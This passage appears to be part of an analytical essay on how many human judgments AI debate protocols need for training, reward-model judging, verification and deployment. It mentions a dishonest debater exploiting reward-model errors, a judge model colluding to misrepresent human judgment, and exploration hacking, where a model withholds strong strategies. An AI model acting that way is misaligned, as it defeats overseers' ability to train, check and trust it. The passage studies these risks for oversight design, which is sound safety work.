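If a developer had people judge every subclaim to teach B, 100,000 prover-estimator debates with w = 10 and h = 4 would require 4 million judgments. At one minute each, this is about 33 years of work for one person, compared with ten months for judging only the final claims.

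### A model in place of the raters

Developers usually save labels by training a reward model on a limited set of human judgments, then using it in place of people as often as the training run requires. With this approach, N, f, m and R no longer determine how many human judgments debate needs. People only label the reward model's training examples and check its outputs.

Using a reward model solves two of the noisy protocol's problems. The model can output its probability directly, so the judge doesn't need 19.9 million samples to measure it. The debaters can also query the same model, so they know exactly what the judge's answer will be. The remaining difficulty is the difference between the model and the people it imitates.

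That difference weakens both guarantees, because completeness and soundness now refer to the conclusion the plan would reach with the reward model's answers. An honest A that defends what people would conclude can lose, and a dishonest A can win by finding a question the model answers differently from people.

The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of the model's errors if the model is close to the raters on every question. If its probability is never more than δ away from the share of raters who would say yes, the plan's chance of answering "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The published guarantee leaves 10 percentage points between each side's winning chance and 50%, so the honest side still wins more often than not as long as Kδ is below 0.1. This means the model's error must stay below 10 percentage points at K = 1 and below 2.5 at K = 4.

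This is far looser than the 0.08 points the debaters need when people judge, because a human judge tests A's figure against the raters within a narrow tolerance, while a model judge tests it only against the model. But the protocol for human judges exposes a bad prediction whenever B challenges it, whereas no debate judged by a reward model reveals that the model's judgments have drifted from people's.

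The developer therefore has to test the model outside the debates. Measuring the raters' share on one question to within 2.5 points takes about 1,500 answers. Asking 1,500 different questions, with one rater answering each, takes as many answers but shows only whether the model is right on average. The questions have to come from recent debates, as they do when the developer measures the raters' errors.

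Buhl and colleagues assume a simulated human judge from the start. Their safety case needs a limit on how far the human judgments are from the truth and another on how far the simulation is from the human judgments. They count only systematic errors, because they expect random ones to average out during training.

The raters' error and the simulation's error can add up. At K = 1, the allowance for both is 10 points. If rhetoric moved the raters by 8.6 points, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 1.4 points would be left for the simulation's error. At K = 4, the raters' error alone would exceed the allowance.

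To measure the first error, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where people can check the answers. They warn that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and that it is unclear how small the error has to be. They worry about the second error mainly because a capable judge model could misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They would use tests to argue that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but they doubt that this argument will work for very capable judges. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

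### The cost of checking that training worked

At the end of a run, the developer needs to know whether A has become honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that in prover-estimator debate, the developer can tell from A's average payoff. Measuring that payoff also requires human answers, and it can require more of them than training does.

With ρ = 2, h = 4 and ε = 0.05, and under the conditions of the paper's theorem, an A that is honest whenever possible earns an average of at least 0.9/32 (about 0.0281) per debate. An A that is wrong on a quarter of the questions earns at most 0.8/32 (0.0250) against a suitable B. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to measure the average payoff to within half the difference, about 0.0016.

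For payoffs between −1 and 1, which the paper's definition of a debate protocol requires, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 3 million debates for 95% confidence. Each debate needs one human answer. At a minute per answer, this takes 50,000 hours, 30 times as long as judging the 100,000 training debates.

Payoffs in the protocol as printed don't quite stay within that range. If A wins the full stake in every round, its payoffs add up to almost 2, and the lowest possible total is almost −2. This wider range raises the number of debates to about 11.5 million.

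Both numbers assume that payoffs vary as much as possible. About 390,000 debates would be enough if the typical spread were 0.5, and 4,000 if it were 0.05, as in the prime number example. The developer can estimate the spread from the first few thousand debates, but a small spread in that sample may only mean that no rare, large payoff has turned up yet.

Even 3 million debates give a weak assurance, because ε = 0.05 rules out only an A that is wrong on at least a quarter of questions. To rule out an error rate of 5%, the developer needs ε = 0.01, which takes 25 times as many debates, or about 75 million. Each additional round of debate multiplies the number of debates needed by ρ², which is 4 here.

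A high payoff is also evidence of honesty only if B is playing well. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. If B avoided its best objections, A's payoff would be high whether or not A was honest. One test they suggest is to stop updating A and continue to train B. If A's payoff hardly falls, that is evidence that training had already reached the equilibrium. The test needs more debates to train B, and measuring A's payoff again at the same precision requires at least another 3 million answers.

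The protocol of Li and colleagues would need far fewer human labels for this check, because an honest A never loses under it. With ρ = 2 and h = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a false answer. If A were wrong on a quarter of questions, it would lose at least one debate in 64 on average. A developer who saw A win 191 debates in a row, on randomly chosen questions, could rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 5% would take about 960 wins in a row.

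This check depends on the final human answers being right. If raters misjudge 0.1% of the final questions, a perfectly honest A would fail the 191-debate test about 17% of the time. After each loss, the developer could ask more raters about the question that caused it, which would add few answers because losses would be rare.

### Once the system is in use

The plan in the 2024 paper needs no human answers after training. The debates still run, which adds only computing time, but the debaters get no human correction if users start asking questions unlike those in training.

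Buhl and colleagues think training must continue while the system is in use. In their safety case, the agent debates each answer and action, and the developer updates the models at regular intervals. The number of human judgments needed therefore keeps growing.

Their example is an agent that works in a sealed data centre for 12 hours and does what would take a person one to two weeks. At 40 hours a week, each run saves 2,400 to 4,800 minutes of human work. If people spent a minute judging one question per action, a run with more than 4,800 actions would use more human time than it saved. A simulated judge avoids this problem, leaving people only to keep checking the simulation against human judgments.

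The repeats R also matter at the end of each run, when the developer holds several debates about the agent's research paper and uses the paper only if it wins all of them. Under the noisy-judge theorem, a sound paper may win each debate only 60% of the time, so it would win ten in a row less than 1% of the time. If each debate were 99% reliable, the paper would win all ten about 90% of the time. Reaching that reliability by majority vote would take about 130 repeats of each debate, or 1,300 debates in total for one paper.
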